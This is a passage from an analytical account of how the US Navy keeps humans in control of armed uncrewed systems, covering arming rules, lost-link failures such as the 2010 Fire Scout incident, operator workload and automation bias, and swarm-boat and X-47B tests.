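Suppose, for illustration, that faults falsely produce the arming message on one patrol in 10,000, and the firing message equally often. If the faults are independent, both messages will appear on one patrol in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). But if 1 per cent of the faults produce both messages, perhaps because the same computer generates them, the chance rises to about one in a million (1/10,000 × 1/100).

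In a fleet of 100 boats that each make 200 patrols a year, guns that needed only one message to fire would fire by mistake about twice a year in total. Requiring two messages would reduce this to once in 5,000 years if the messages were fully independent, and to about once in 50 years if they had the shared fault. The second message is worth having even if it is not fully independent, but an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of mistaken firings a hundredfold.

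A third message would not help if the same fault produced it too. Separate power supplies, processors and software would help more, because they remove the shared cause. Another rule in the guide is that designers should minimise failures with a common cause. One of its examples is a robot whose operator must take three independent actions to fire.

This arithmetic does not apply to a deliberate shot at the wrong target. An operator who mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker will send both messages on purpose, and both will be valid. The guide lists "inadvertent firing" and firing on unintended targets as different kinds of mishap, and the two-message rule mainly prevents the first. None of the 19 design rules deals specifically with recognising the right target, although one requires the system to supply enough information for safe operation.

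The rule requires separate actions, but the same person can take them. Suppose a second sailor had to send the firing message, and each sailor misidentifies one boat in 100. If they judge independently, both will misidentify the same boat about once in 10,000 boats. If they look at the same screen and the software has labelled the boat as hostile, they will probably make the same mistake, and the joint error rate will stay close to one in 100. A second sailor therefore adds much protection only if that sailor has other evidence to look at.

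### Whether a computer can authorise a shot

Both messages must come from an "authorized entity", which under the 2007 guide can be a computer. The guide defines the term as an "individual operator or control element" with authority to direct or control the system's functions or mission. Its glossary defines a control element as an electro-mechanical part of the system that controls it and can make decisions, and counts computers as electro-mechanical. The main text also describes the authorized entity as "human or machine" and says that a human controller may no longer be "a valid assumption" as autonomy increases.

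The two-message rule therefore does not guarantee that a person stays in the loop. Three arrangements could satisfy it if the messages were independent and came in the right order. A sailor ashore could send both messages for every shot, which would put that sailor in the loop. The sailor could instead arm the gun at the start of the patrol and leave a computer aboard the warship to send each firing message. Or one computer could arm the gun and another could fire it, with nobody involved.

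The guide illustrates the rule with the Auto-Special mode of Aegis, which works "without human input" once the crew has switched it on. It does not explain which two messages Aegis uses, or how they could come from outside the ship that launches the missile. Perhaps switching on the mode counts as one of the two actions. If so, a captain can complete one of the two actions required for a shot hours before any target appears.

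The rule still prevents a single robot from authorising its own shot from start to finish, because at least one of the two messages must originate outside the vehicle that carries the weapon. That outside source may be another machine, which fits Canning's concept of machines that attack weapons without asking anyone for permission. However, Canning was only one of some 60 contributors and may not have influenced the wording.

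The definition is reasonable for a document about accidents, because an engineer can prevent a short circuit from firing a gun without deciding whether a person or a program should give the order. But a reader who sees "two messages from an authorized entity" in a specification could easily assume that a sailor has to operate two switches. The reader would have to check the particular system's design and concept of operations to find out whether a person approves each shot.

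### What a robot should do when the link fails

An operator can abort only while the radio link works. The guide therefore requires the machine to move to a "pre-determined and expected state and mode" if it unexpectedly loses the link. "Pre-determined" means that the plan includes this state, and "expected" means that the operators intend that part of the plan to take effect. The rule does not cover planned losses of contact, such as when an underwater vehicle is out of reach for most of its mission.

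The guide gives the example of an armed aircraft that receives an order to fire just as its link fails. The aircraft turns for home as planned, and the link returns on the way. It may then carry out the old order, which could still be in its memory even though the operator believes it has lapsed. Designers can prevent this by giving each message a time limit and making the weapons return to a known state when contact resumes.

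The 2007 rule requires predictable behaviour, but predictable behaviour can still be harmful. A designer could plan for a boat that loses communications to go home, stop, or continue its mission. A boat that stops may drift into other ships or be captured. If boats always go home, an enemy can clear them from the harbour with a radio jammer. If a boat continues to attack, nobody can stop it, yet the rule could still allow this as a predetermined and expected state.

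### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 the Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, near its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. A Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that the helicopter should then have returned to the airfield at once and landed. Instead it flew about 23 miles north and north-west, into the restricted airspace around the capital.

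The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and brought the helicopter back to the field. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, they had been out of contact for about 20 minutes and the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington. Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario* later placed it "just miles shy of the White House", but the Navy's figure is more credible because the airfield is about 60 miles from the city. If the helicopter covered the 23 miles in those 20 minutes, it was about 35 minutes from Washington at that speed.

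Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) quotes Admiral Sandy Winnefeld on whether air defence commanders should let the helicopter run out of fuel and "hopefully crash in a farmer's field" or shoot it down. Fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control, though Winnefeld said commanders were "not close" to ordering a shootdown. The helicopter was unarmed and had signalled to air traffic controllers that it had lost communications.

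The Navy blamed a software fault. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which draws on Aviation Week, a command most likely reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, so the software abandoned the routine and the helicopter flew on. The Fire Scout had the predetermined behaviour that the guide recommends, but a badly timed message apparently prevented it from starting. The guide had already warned designers about intermittent links, undelivered messages and commands that arrive at the wrong moment.

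Ordinary flight testing can easily miss a fault of this kind. The Navy said the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. Suppose the link failed once every 10 hours, operators sent a command once a minute, and the fault occurred only if a command arrived within a particular half-second. The fault would occur in about one of every 120 link failures, or once every 1,200 flying hours. Engineers could find it much sooner by using a simulator to send commands at the moment the link fails, thousands of times.

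The Navy grounded the aircraft, restricted how it could operate and changed the software to correct the fault. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reported that flights would resume on 20 September in Yuma, Arizona, instead of Maryland. The move to the desert would reduce the danger if a helicopter strayed again.

If the Fire Scout had carried missiles, the fault alone would not have fired them, because steering and shooting are separate functions. But nobody could have sent it an abort command for 20 minutes, and the lost-link routine, the only safeguard left, had failed.

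### The guidance that applies now

The current version of the 2007 guide is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). It replaces the term "authorized entity" with "command entity", a human with authority over the system, and "control entity", which may be a human or software. The command entity can authorise software to take control and can withdraw that authority.

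The new guide also adds a rule that weapons should fire only with the consent of a human, or of a control entity under criteria that the operator has established or verified beforehand. Another new rule limits autonomous attacks to targets that "an authorized human" has defined in advance. Software may therefore still give the final order, but only after a person has made some decision about the target.

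That decision may come as early as launch, which counts as authorisation to fire in one of the guide's examples. How much control the operator then has depends on how narrowly they described the target. Specifying "small, fast boats" leaves most of the decision to the software, while specifying one particular warship leaves almost none.

The guide is also not entirely consistent about software. Its notes advise that artificial intelligence should not control the functions for engaging and firing, but its rule on consent allows the control entity to be software. One way to reconcile the two is to let conventional software with fixed, testable rules give the order, and to bar systems that learn or behave unpredictably from controlling engagement or firing. The guide does not clearly make this distinction.

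The requirement for separate arming and firing messages has moved from the rules into the notes, under a broader rule against unintended firing. Software may still send both messages. The guidance on lost links is now stricter, and a system that has been out of contact for a set time should return to a safe state, not just an expected one. The abort function should be separate from any artificial intelligence, and may need its own command channel, so that a software fault cannot disable it.

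These rules are recommendations. A programme that departs from them should record its engineering reasons and have the appropriate authority accept the added risk. The guide does not change the department's separate policy on autonomous weapons.

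## How many machines one operator can supervise

An operator can abort an attack only after noticing a problem, and an operator supervising ten robots may be watching a different one at the time. The Navy still wanted each sailor to run several machines, and in the 2000s it helped pay for experiments on how many one person could handle.

### Why the Navy wanted fewer operators

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine and steps in when needed, while a computer does the steering. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, divided the control of an unmanned aircraft into three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying, the next takes it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as sensors or weapons. An operator who flies the aircraft by hand has little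 attention left for the other two loops. In all the multi-vehicle experiments they compared, an autopilot did the flying. In service, operators still outnumbered aircraft, and one Predator needed a crew of two.

Carreno, Galdorisi and colleagues, at the Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center Pacific, a Navy laboratory in San Diego, called the established pattern "one-man, one-joystick, one-vehicle" in *Autonomous Systems* (2010). They objected mainly to the cost of crews, as Canning had for armed robots. The crew of an aircraft over Iraq could work from Nevada and go home after a shift, but a robot launched from a ship needs operators and technicians aboard, and each of them needs a bunk and meals. Carreno and colleagues attributed close to 70 per cent of a ship's operating cost to people. They also warned that a new unmanned system could need more people than the crewed one it was meant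 to replace, because commanders, like the developers, were reluctant to see it fail.

### What operators decided in SUMMIT and the San Diego systems

In April 2008 the Office of Naval Research hired Lockheed Martin to develop SUMMIT, short for Supervision of Unmanned vehicles Mission Management by Interactive Teams. StrategyPage's *Robots That Work Together On Their Own* (2010) reported that it would let a smaller team run the air, surface and undersea vehicles that search for mines. Normally, each operator ran one vehicle for a whole mission and saw little of the others' information, so one could be overloaded while another had nothing to do. SUMMIT put the whole team's tasks on a shared display. The vehicles did most of the searching, while the operators decided who would take which task and analysed the results.

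In a trial, Navy personnel finished the analysis in half the time, and their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next) improved by 22 per cent, according to a Lockheed Martin statement in Shephard Media's *US Navy awards Lockheed Martin contract to Pioneer Technology*. The statement omits the number of participants and how the company measured their awareness. SUMMIT later directed a robot boat on mine missions during a ten-day demonstration, according to Shephard Media's *Textron Systems' CUSV excels during SUMMIT* (2011). Mine-hunting suits this way of working because an operator who is unsure about an image can usually look again or pass it to a colleague, while an operator deciding whether to shoot at an approaching boat may not have time to do either.

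The San Diego laboratory developed the Multi-robot Operator Control Unit (MOCU), which let one person control different kinds of vehicle from a single console instead of a separate one for each type. The Navy built it into the mine-hunting and anti-submarine equipment of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship. The operator still had to direct the vehicles when using MOCU.

The laboratory also supported a more ambitious project, UV Sentry, run by the Office of Naval Research and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. Its vehicles were to plan their missions and divide the tasks among themselves, and its software was to detect unusual behaviour and determine intent. The hardest part of guarding a harbour is working out whether a fast boat means to attack, and here the software would do that and then show the operator the result. Carreno and colleagues described an operator who mainly receives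 finished information. They listed the "engagement of threats" among the system's purposes but did not specify who would approve an engagement.

### Fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle

Engineers estimate an operator's capacity with a figure called fan-out. It depends on how long a machine can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable (neglect time) and how long the operator then needs to put it right (interaction time):

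fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot boat can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. While the first boat runs alone, the operator can give six others 20 seconds each.

This assumes that the operator turns to each boat the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

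fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each boat waits 20 seconds for the operator, the result falls to 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

Even without waiting, seven boats would be too many. They would need 140 seconds of work in each 140-second cycle, which leaves the operator no pause. Earlier experiments had found that performance drops markedly when people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit allows 98 seconds of work per cycle, enough for four boats. Even four boats will sometimes need the operator at the same time. If each needs attention a seventh of the time, at random moments, there is a 37 per cent chance that when one boat needs the operator, at least one of the other three does too (1 − (6/7)³).

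Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in a simulator, with partial funding from the Office of Naval Research. Twelve people, mostly officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13. Waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a danger area. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The cut was smallest in the most automated version, where operators no longer had to arm and fire the weapons themselves but still had to judge whether each attack was appropriate and change the aircraft's routes.

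Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But if most of the delay comes from not noticing, faster software will not remove it. The number of machines one person can supervise also varies with the job. *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004) concluded that it was feasible for one person to control two robot vehicles driving through desert or woodland. In some simulations, one person managed a dozen missiles.

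Fan-out has a more basic limitation for armed machines. It counts the machines that one person can keep working acceptably, and a designer may define "acceptable" as staying on course. A sailor could keep seven boats on course and still have no time to examine any boat's proposed targets.

### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

Earlier Tomahawks followed a fixed plan after launch. The Navy designed a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, so that an operator could redirect it to another target in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike and wanted some to circle until a target appeared.

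Mary Cummings and her colleagues tested 42 Navy personnel on a two-screen simulator. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirected some of them to urgent new targets, and answered questions sent by chat. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues later put the limit at 12 missiles per operator, so a strike of 128 missiles would need 11 operators. Air traffic controllers' performance declines similarly between about 11 and 17 aircraft. However, another experiment with 42 university students did not confirm the estimates for missiles, so 12 is not a firm limit.

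The task was also easier than supervising armed robots. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and superiors supplied the targets. The operator chose which missile to send based on fuel, warhead and arrival time, but did not have to determine whether an object on the ground was a launcher or a lorry. Twelve is therefore a poor guide to how many robots one person could supervise if that person might have to decide, for each robot, whether a target is lawful.

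The chat messages seriously distracted participants. Cummings (2004) reported in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that many answered every message before dealing with an urgent target, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last. Those who kept chatting more than ten seconds after an urgent notice tended to score worse overall, although the correlation was modest (−0.29) and Cummings called the analysis exploratory. The distraction was realistic, because the Navy was already using chat between ships in the 2003 Iraq war.

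Results on situation awareness were less consistent. In 2004, Cummings found no significant difference in awareness between workload levels, and suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough or that the chat box itself was distracting people. In the later analysis, awareness was significantly worse with 16 missiles.

### Management by consent and management by exception

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. For weapons, these modes correspond to having a person "in the loop" and "on the loop," respectively.

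Management by exception saves effort because the operator doesn't have to act when the machine's choice is correct. When Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier experiments, they found that operators managed four or five vehicles under management by consent with some automatic navigation. They associated the increase to between eight and twelve with management by exception. That interpretation is open to doubt, because their own table classifies the Tomahawk operators, who account for the twelve, as working by consent. Those operators' missiles navigated entirely by themselves, so automatic navigation may explain much of the increase. A navy might therefore be able to assign more machines to each operator while still requiring consent.

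Requiring an operator's approval protects people only if the operator sometimes refuses it. Under either arrangement, operators can show automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it, even when it is wrong. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe experiments by Dunlap in which operators approved or rejected attack plans proposed by simulated combat aircraft. The plans were usually right, and the operators became used to accepting them. With more automation, the operators destroyed more things that were not targets.

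Dahlgren's laboratory supported a test of this bias for the Tomahawk, with funding from the Office of Naval Research. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose a missile for a new target. Each student did this once with a computer's ranking of the candidate missiles and once without. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer lacked a piece of intelligence that they had.

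The students decided faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Part of that difference may be because the case with conflicting intelligence was harder, and Cummings and Guerlain did not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with a better comparison. Correct advice helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft, but pilots who received wrong advice did worse than those who received none.

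As a precaution, the Tomahawk designers removed the computer's recommendation of which missile to use. They still let it find the missiles that could reach a target, which is tedious work with fixed rules. This suggests a sensible division of work for other weapons too, in which software rules out the impossible options and the operator chooses among the rest.

Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* also reports mistaken attacks in the twelve-person aircraft experiment. Superiors sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and the operator then had to prevent the attack. Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy sessions and two in the quiet ones, so the rates were about 19 per cent (7 of 36) and 4 per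 cent (1 of 24).

In the management-by-exception version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Its users scored best on questions about what was currently happening, yet they destroyed more cancelled targets than people who had a graphical timeline and fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell took this as a sign of automation bias. But people who had a plain table and no automatic firing also made more of these mistakes than the timeline group, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The experiment is weak evidence that management by exception causes operators to attack the wrong targets, though it is fairly good evidence that busy operators do so.

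The experiments also do not establish that management by consent is generally safer. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that it gave better performance and awareness than management by exception with up to four aircraft, but a second study found no difference. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the version closest to management by consent did worst in the busy sessions. It recommended schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft.

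### When approval leaves no time for judgement

Suppose one sailor supervises six armed boats around a warship, and six speedboats approach at once. As in the earlier example of an attack on an anchored warship, each speedboat would arrive 50 seconds after a robot identifies it as a threat. The sailor can judge only two of the six before they arrive if studying the pictures of each one takes 20 seconds.

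Under management by consent, the other four robots hold fire and the warship may be hit. Under management by exception, they fire at boats that nobody has examined. The sailor could avoid both outcomes by approving all six attacks at about eight seconds each. Every shot would then have a recorded human approval, but the sailor would have had less than half the time needed to judge each attack. The sailor would formally be in the loop but would mostly be passing on the software's decisions.

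The number of armed machines per operator should therefore depend on the worst minute the operator is likely to face. In this example the limit is two boats, even if fan-out calculated from a quiet patrol gives seven. A navy that staffed for that minute would lose much of the saving that made supervisory control attractive, unless operators could call in colleagues when an attack began, as SUMMIT allowed for mine-hunting.

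Real operators have faced similar limits. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues state that the Patriot batteries in Iraq fired automatically unless an operator vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. The displays were confusing and often wrong, so in that time an operator would have needed to find a reason for doubt, check it and act on it.

In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, an introduction to a NATO group's work, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) warned that limited radio capacity and incomplete sensor coverage can leave a remote operator with a "keyhole perspective". They also expected that people who rely almost entirely on automation would be overloaded whenever something abnormal happened. The supervisor would then have to take back control of many machines with little help from the software.

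### Whether better displays can restore judgement

Many of these failures came from poor displays and badly timed messages, which engineers can improve. Cummings cites research by Czerwinski and colleagues in which messages disrupted people less if the computer held them until a suitable point in the task. In the Tomahawk simulator, software could have delayed routine questions while an urgent target was waiting. Researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory built a model that predicts overload partly from where operators look and could warn a commander before mistakes begin.

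The Navy applied some of these ideas in CaSHMI, a control display for air and undersea vehicles. Morrison, Ewart and colleagues designed it with sailors who operated such vehicles, as they describe in *Development of Control Station Human-Machine Interface (CaSHMI) for Unmanned Systems*. It keeps a summary of every vehicle in view while the operator works on one, and makes more serious alerts more prominent. These features address operators' failure to notice that a vehicle needs attention, which caused most of the waiting in the aircraft experiment. In 2016, operators used CaSHMI to give undersea vehicles new tasks during live exercises. The team's modelling predicted improvements in adjusting a vehicle's speed and altitude and in monitoring routes, but it did not measure whether operators would catch a wrongly identified target.

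A clearer display can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the aircraft experiment, the software shaded the periods on the timeline when the operator would probably be too busy. Operators under pressure treated a distant, unlikely problem as seriously as an imminent one, and did worse than people who had the same timeline without shading. In another laboratory experiment, people searched images using visual cues that were wrong 17 per cent of the time. The cue that helped most overall was also the one people were most likely to follow when it was wrong.

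Training does not remove the problem either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits to show that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. For an armed robot, one useful qualification test would be to insert wrong targets into exercises without warning and count how many the operator rejects.

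Recent demonstrations have measured the machines' performance more than their operators'. *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, describes a 2025 trial in which three robot boats detected and classified simulated enemy vessels, alerted one another and moved together to intercept them. It does not report how many of the software's identifications a person checked, or how well. Its writer, George Galdorisi, was on the San Diego team that argued against "one-man, one-joystick, one-vehicle" in 2010. About fifteen years later, he wrote that most of the Navy's unmanned platforms still needed a controller in the loop all the time.

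## Tests at sea and in the air: robot boats, the X-47B and Sea Hunter

Most experiments on supervising several machines took place in simulators. In August 2014 the Office of Naval Research tested it on the water, with one sailor overseeing as many as 13 boats on the James River in Virginia. The Navy had landed an uncrewed jet, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier in 2013, and in 2018 an uncrewed ship, Sea Hunter, sailed to Hawaii and back. Nobody fired a weapon in any of these tests. Since then, uncrewed American boats have fired missiles in exercises and, in July 2026, attacked a naval base in Iran.

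### How CARACaS steers a boat

The boats on the James River ran CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed. Some of its components came from Mars rover software. Tech Briefs described CARACaS in 2008 as having three connected programs, called engines, and a "world model", a stored picture of the vehicle's surroundings.

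The perception engine builds this picture from the boat's sensors. Tucker's *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* lists these as ordinary all-round radar and daylight and infrared cameras. The boats also share what they detect, but combining their reports is difficult because two boats on opposite sides of a ferry see it at different bearings and distances. If the software fails to match the two reports, it will "see double", as Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2* (2016) puts it, and show a second ferry that doesn't exist.

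The planning engine uses the boat's goals and current state to draw up a list of activities that meets as many of the goals as possible within limits such as fuel. When something changes, it finds the conflict, such as two tasks that need the same boat at once, and changes only that part of the plan. This makes replanning fast, although a complete search might find a better plan.

The behaviour engine turns the plan into steering. Several behaviours run at the same time, each scoring the possible manoeuvres, and the engine combines the scores. Suppose a boat is chasing a suspect vessel while a ferry crosses ahead. With invented scores out of 10, the pursuit behaviour might give 10 to going straight on, 8 to a slight turn and 3 to a sharp turn. Collision avoidance might give the same three 1, 8 and 10. The totals are 11, 16 and 13, so the boat makes the slight turn, which is not the fastest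 way to pursue the vessel but is good enough for both purposes.

JPL's engineers formally verified the core set of behaviours so that they combine predictably. This proof covers the steering logic, but it cannot establish whether an object recorded as a ferry in the world model is really a ferry, or whether anyone may lawfully shoot at it.

### Thirteen boats on the James River

The exercise lasted two weeks and simulated a large ship passing through a strait such as Hormuz. The escorts included inflatable boats of seven and eleven metres and fast craft built as targets. According to JPL's *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*, the chief of naval research requested the exercise to demonstrate what the boats could do and how mature the technology was. The organisers therefore had less reason to look for conditions in which the boats would fail.

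In both accounts of how the boats were alerted, people, not the software, identified the hostile vessel on the river. Tucker describes a helicopter crew that saw a boat moving too close to the large ship and relayed a message. Breaking Defense (2014) reported that the sailor in charge then ordered some of the escorts to stop it. In a Stars and Stripes article, reprinted by Government Technology as *Navy Debuts Unmanned Robotic Boats with New Swarm Capability*, the aircraft signalled the boats directly.

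After receiving the order, the boats chose their own routes around dozens of ships and obstacles, closed in together and blocked the other vessel's path. They flashed lights and broadcast warnings by loudspeaker, much as Canning had proposed for armed robots, while the large ship moved on. The Stars and Stripes article describes the "enemy" as a single ship that stayed still throughout, which would have made it far easier to surround than a speedboat. Breaking Defense describes a craft that approached with a human pilot, so the target may have behaved differently between runs.

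Reports also disagree about how many boats left the ship to approach the target. Breaking Defense wrote that the five most capable boats intercepted the target while eight less autonomous ones stayed with the ship. De Luce (2014), in *US Navy to deploy armed, robotic patrol boats*, wrote that five stayed on guard and eight investigated. The caption of a Navy photograph of 14 August, published by Federal News Network (2015), supports De Luce's version for at least one run, since it describes eight target craft moving to blocking positions.

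A Navy photo caption of 13 August, reproduced by NDU Press, also casts some doubt on how autonomous the boats were. It calls four of the blocking boats "remotely operated", though this may just be the usual description of that type of craft. But the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) also states that the 13 boats used "either autonomous or remote control". The popular description of 13 boats that all steered themselves therefore probably overstates their autonomy.

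### Guns aboard, but no test of firing

According to *Truly autonomous weapon systems*, all 13 boats carried .50-calibre machine guns. Tucker mentions one such gun and a microwave weapon across the whole group, and De Luce writes only that the Navy could fit guns. Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* reported that the Office of Naval Research said the boats had both kinds of weapon.

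The best evidence on whether the boats had guns is a statement by Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then chief of naval research. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that "we had high-powered microwaves on one of our vessels" and that they also had .50-calibre machine guns. The publication added that the experiment involved no live weapons. Some boats therefore had guns that were not ready to fire, but Klunder's statement does not support the claim that every boat had one.

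The Navy's announcement states that a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire. Klunder also promised that a human would always be in the loop when the Navy designated and destroyed a target. But when Breaking Defense asked who would pull the trigger, a spokesman replied that the office had not examined how human approval would fit with rules of engagement. The exercise provided no evidence of how well the Navy's policy of human approval would work.

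The omission matters because Klunder wanted one sailor to control 20 or 30 boats, and one person cannot aim that many machine guns. The sailor would instead select a vessel and leave the aiming and firing to software. Paul Scharre, a specialist in future warfare, compared this to a guided missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has chosen. Scharre thought software would be better than people at obeying a fixed rule, such as never firing towards a friendly ship. He was less confident about an attack from several directions at once, when the Navy might need more people to understand what was happening.

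A boat that lost contact went "dead in the water", and operators had two separate links for halting one that malfunctioned, according to De Luce. The sailor could also take over any boat, the Associated Press (2014) reported in *Navy: Self-guided unmanned patrol boats make debut*. Stopping is sensible on a Virginia river with civilian traffic, but in the Strait of Hormuz a radio jammer could halt the whole escort just before an attack.

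Klunder said that a manoeuvre which used to need 40 people now needed one. That is about right for steering, since three or four sailors normally operate each boat and 13 boats would need 39 to 52. But the count leaves out the helicopter crew who found the target and anyone who would have had to supervise the guns. Klunder also expected the fleet to have the system within a year, but in late 2016 the Office of Naval Research was still planning more development before the next test, according to Defense Daily (2016).

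His claim that the boats would have prevented the attack on the destroyer USS Cole is harder to accept. In October 2000 a small boat full of explosives reached the ship in a Yemeni port and killed 17 sailors. Small boats approach ships in port all the time, and the difficulty was recognising that this one was an attacker. In the James River exercise, people had already identified the hostile boat. A ring of robots that kept every small craft away might have protected the Cole, but that would have been a much broader rule than the one in the exercise.

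### What changed in Chesapeake Bay in 2016

The second demonstration, Swarm II, addressed the recognition problem more directly. According to Motherboard, four boats patrolled part of the lower Chesapeake Bay between 6 September and 3 October 2016, as if guarding the approach to a harbour. When an unknown vessel entered, the boats' software assigned one boat to approach it and classify it as harmless or suspicious. According to *Autonomous Swarmboats* (Smalley, 2016), that boat passed the result to the others, which could help follow the vessel or continue the patrol.

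In 2014 the boats had shared a picture of the river, but each chose its own action. Since they all ran the same program, they might all have chased the first intruder and left the ship unguarded. The new software divided the tasks among the boats. When two "hostile" vessels arrived a few minutes apart, it sent one boat after each and kept two on patrol. It could also reassign tasks if a boat broke down or a vessel left the area.

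| Decision | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Which vessel is suspicious | People | Software, with a supervisor able to overrule it |
| Whether to respond | People | Software |
| Which boat does what | A sailor ordered the interception, and each boat chose its own action | Software shared out the tasks among the boats |
| Which route to take | Software, except for boats under remote control | Software |
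| Whether to fire | A sailor, according to Navy policy; not tested | No guns aboard and no attack function loaded |

Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), who developed the software, wrote that nobody needed to assign tasks to the boats during the mission. JPL went further in its video caption, *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016), and wrote of "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". A supervisor still received status updates and could relabel a vessel as friend or foe. In the terms used for weapons, the operator had moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", though only for patrolling and following.

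The classification was also easier than it would be in a real harbour, because the researchers had loaded images of "enemy" vessels in advance for the software to match with what its cameras saw. This is still difficult from a boat bouncing in spray, and Brizzolara's team at the Office of Naval Research had to develop a method specially for watercraft. But the men who attacked the Cole used a small boat that looked much like any other. Wolf and colleagues' software also inspected vessels to infer their intent, which would be more useful against such an attack. The Navy's announcement gives no error rate for either task.

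How accurate the software must be depends on what the boat does after labelling a vessel. Suppose 200 harmless vessels enter the area each day and the software labels 1 per cent of them hostile. The patrol boats would follow two harmless vessels a day, wasting fuel and annoying the skippers. If the boats had guns and an attack function, the same error rate would cause two mistaken attacks a day unless the supervisor stopped them. According to *Swarm 2*, an "enemy" label could have triggered an attack if the programmers had loaded that function. A demonstration that justifies robot patrols may therefore give very little support for letting the same software start an attack.

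The designers kept radio traffic low so that the boats could work when an enemy disrupts communications, but this may leave a supervisor with little to check the software against. A short message that a vessel is hostile needs much less bandwidth than live pictures, which a person could use to judge independently. Nobody appears to have measured whether the supervisors in 2016 would have noticed a wrong label.

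### The X-47B and the landing it broke off

The X-47B was a tailless jet with no cockpit, built by Northrop Grumman to test whether the Navy could operate such aircraft from carriers. The first of two flew in February 2011. On 10 July 2013, one of them landed twice on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush, catching the arresting wire with its hook as a crewed aircraft does. Software flew the approaches without a pilot steering from the ship, but people decided when to launch the aircraft, where to send it and whether to try another landing.

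The third approach that day is more informative than the two landings. The aircraft had three navigation computers that constantly checked one another. When it was about four miles behind the ship and about two minutes from landing, with its hook and wheels down, one computer produced a result that differed from those of the other two. The aircraft abandoned the landing, flew past the ship and reported the fault to its controllers, who sent it to an airfield ashore (Breaking Defense, 2013).

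The decision to abort the landing is better described as one that engineers had made earlier, although Navy officials called it the aircraft's own. The X-47B could have landed with only one working computer, according to FlightGlobal, but its programmers had instructed it to abort if any of the three showed such a fault. The software detected the fault and applied the rule in the time available. A person then made the less urgent choice between another attempt and a diversion to Wallops Island in Virginia.

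This was a good division of work, but it depended on having a safe alternative. An aircraft with enough fuel can fly past the ship and land somewhere else. Designers can apply the same principle to a weapon by having it hold fire whenever its sensors disagree, as long as nobody will die because of the delay. The rule is also fairly easy to automate because software can measure a disagreement between computers, although it cannot measure whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a shepherd.

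The Navy tried again on 15 July with the second aircraft, which turned back because of a minor fault in its test instruments. FlightGlobal noted that the programme therefore missed its goal of at least three arrested landings aboard a carrier. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* lists 16 approaches over eight months: five planned tests of breaking off, nine touch-and-go landings and two arrested landings. These categories account for all 16, so the total seems to leave out the approach that the aircraft broke off because of a real fault.

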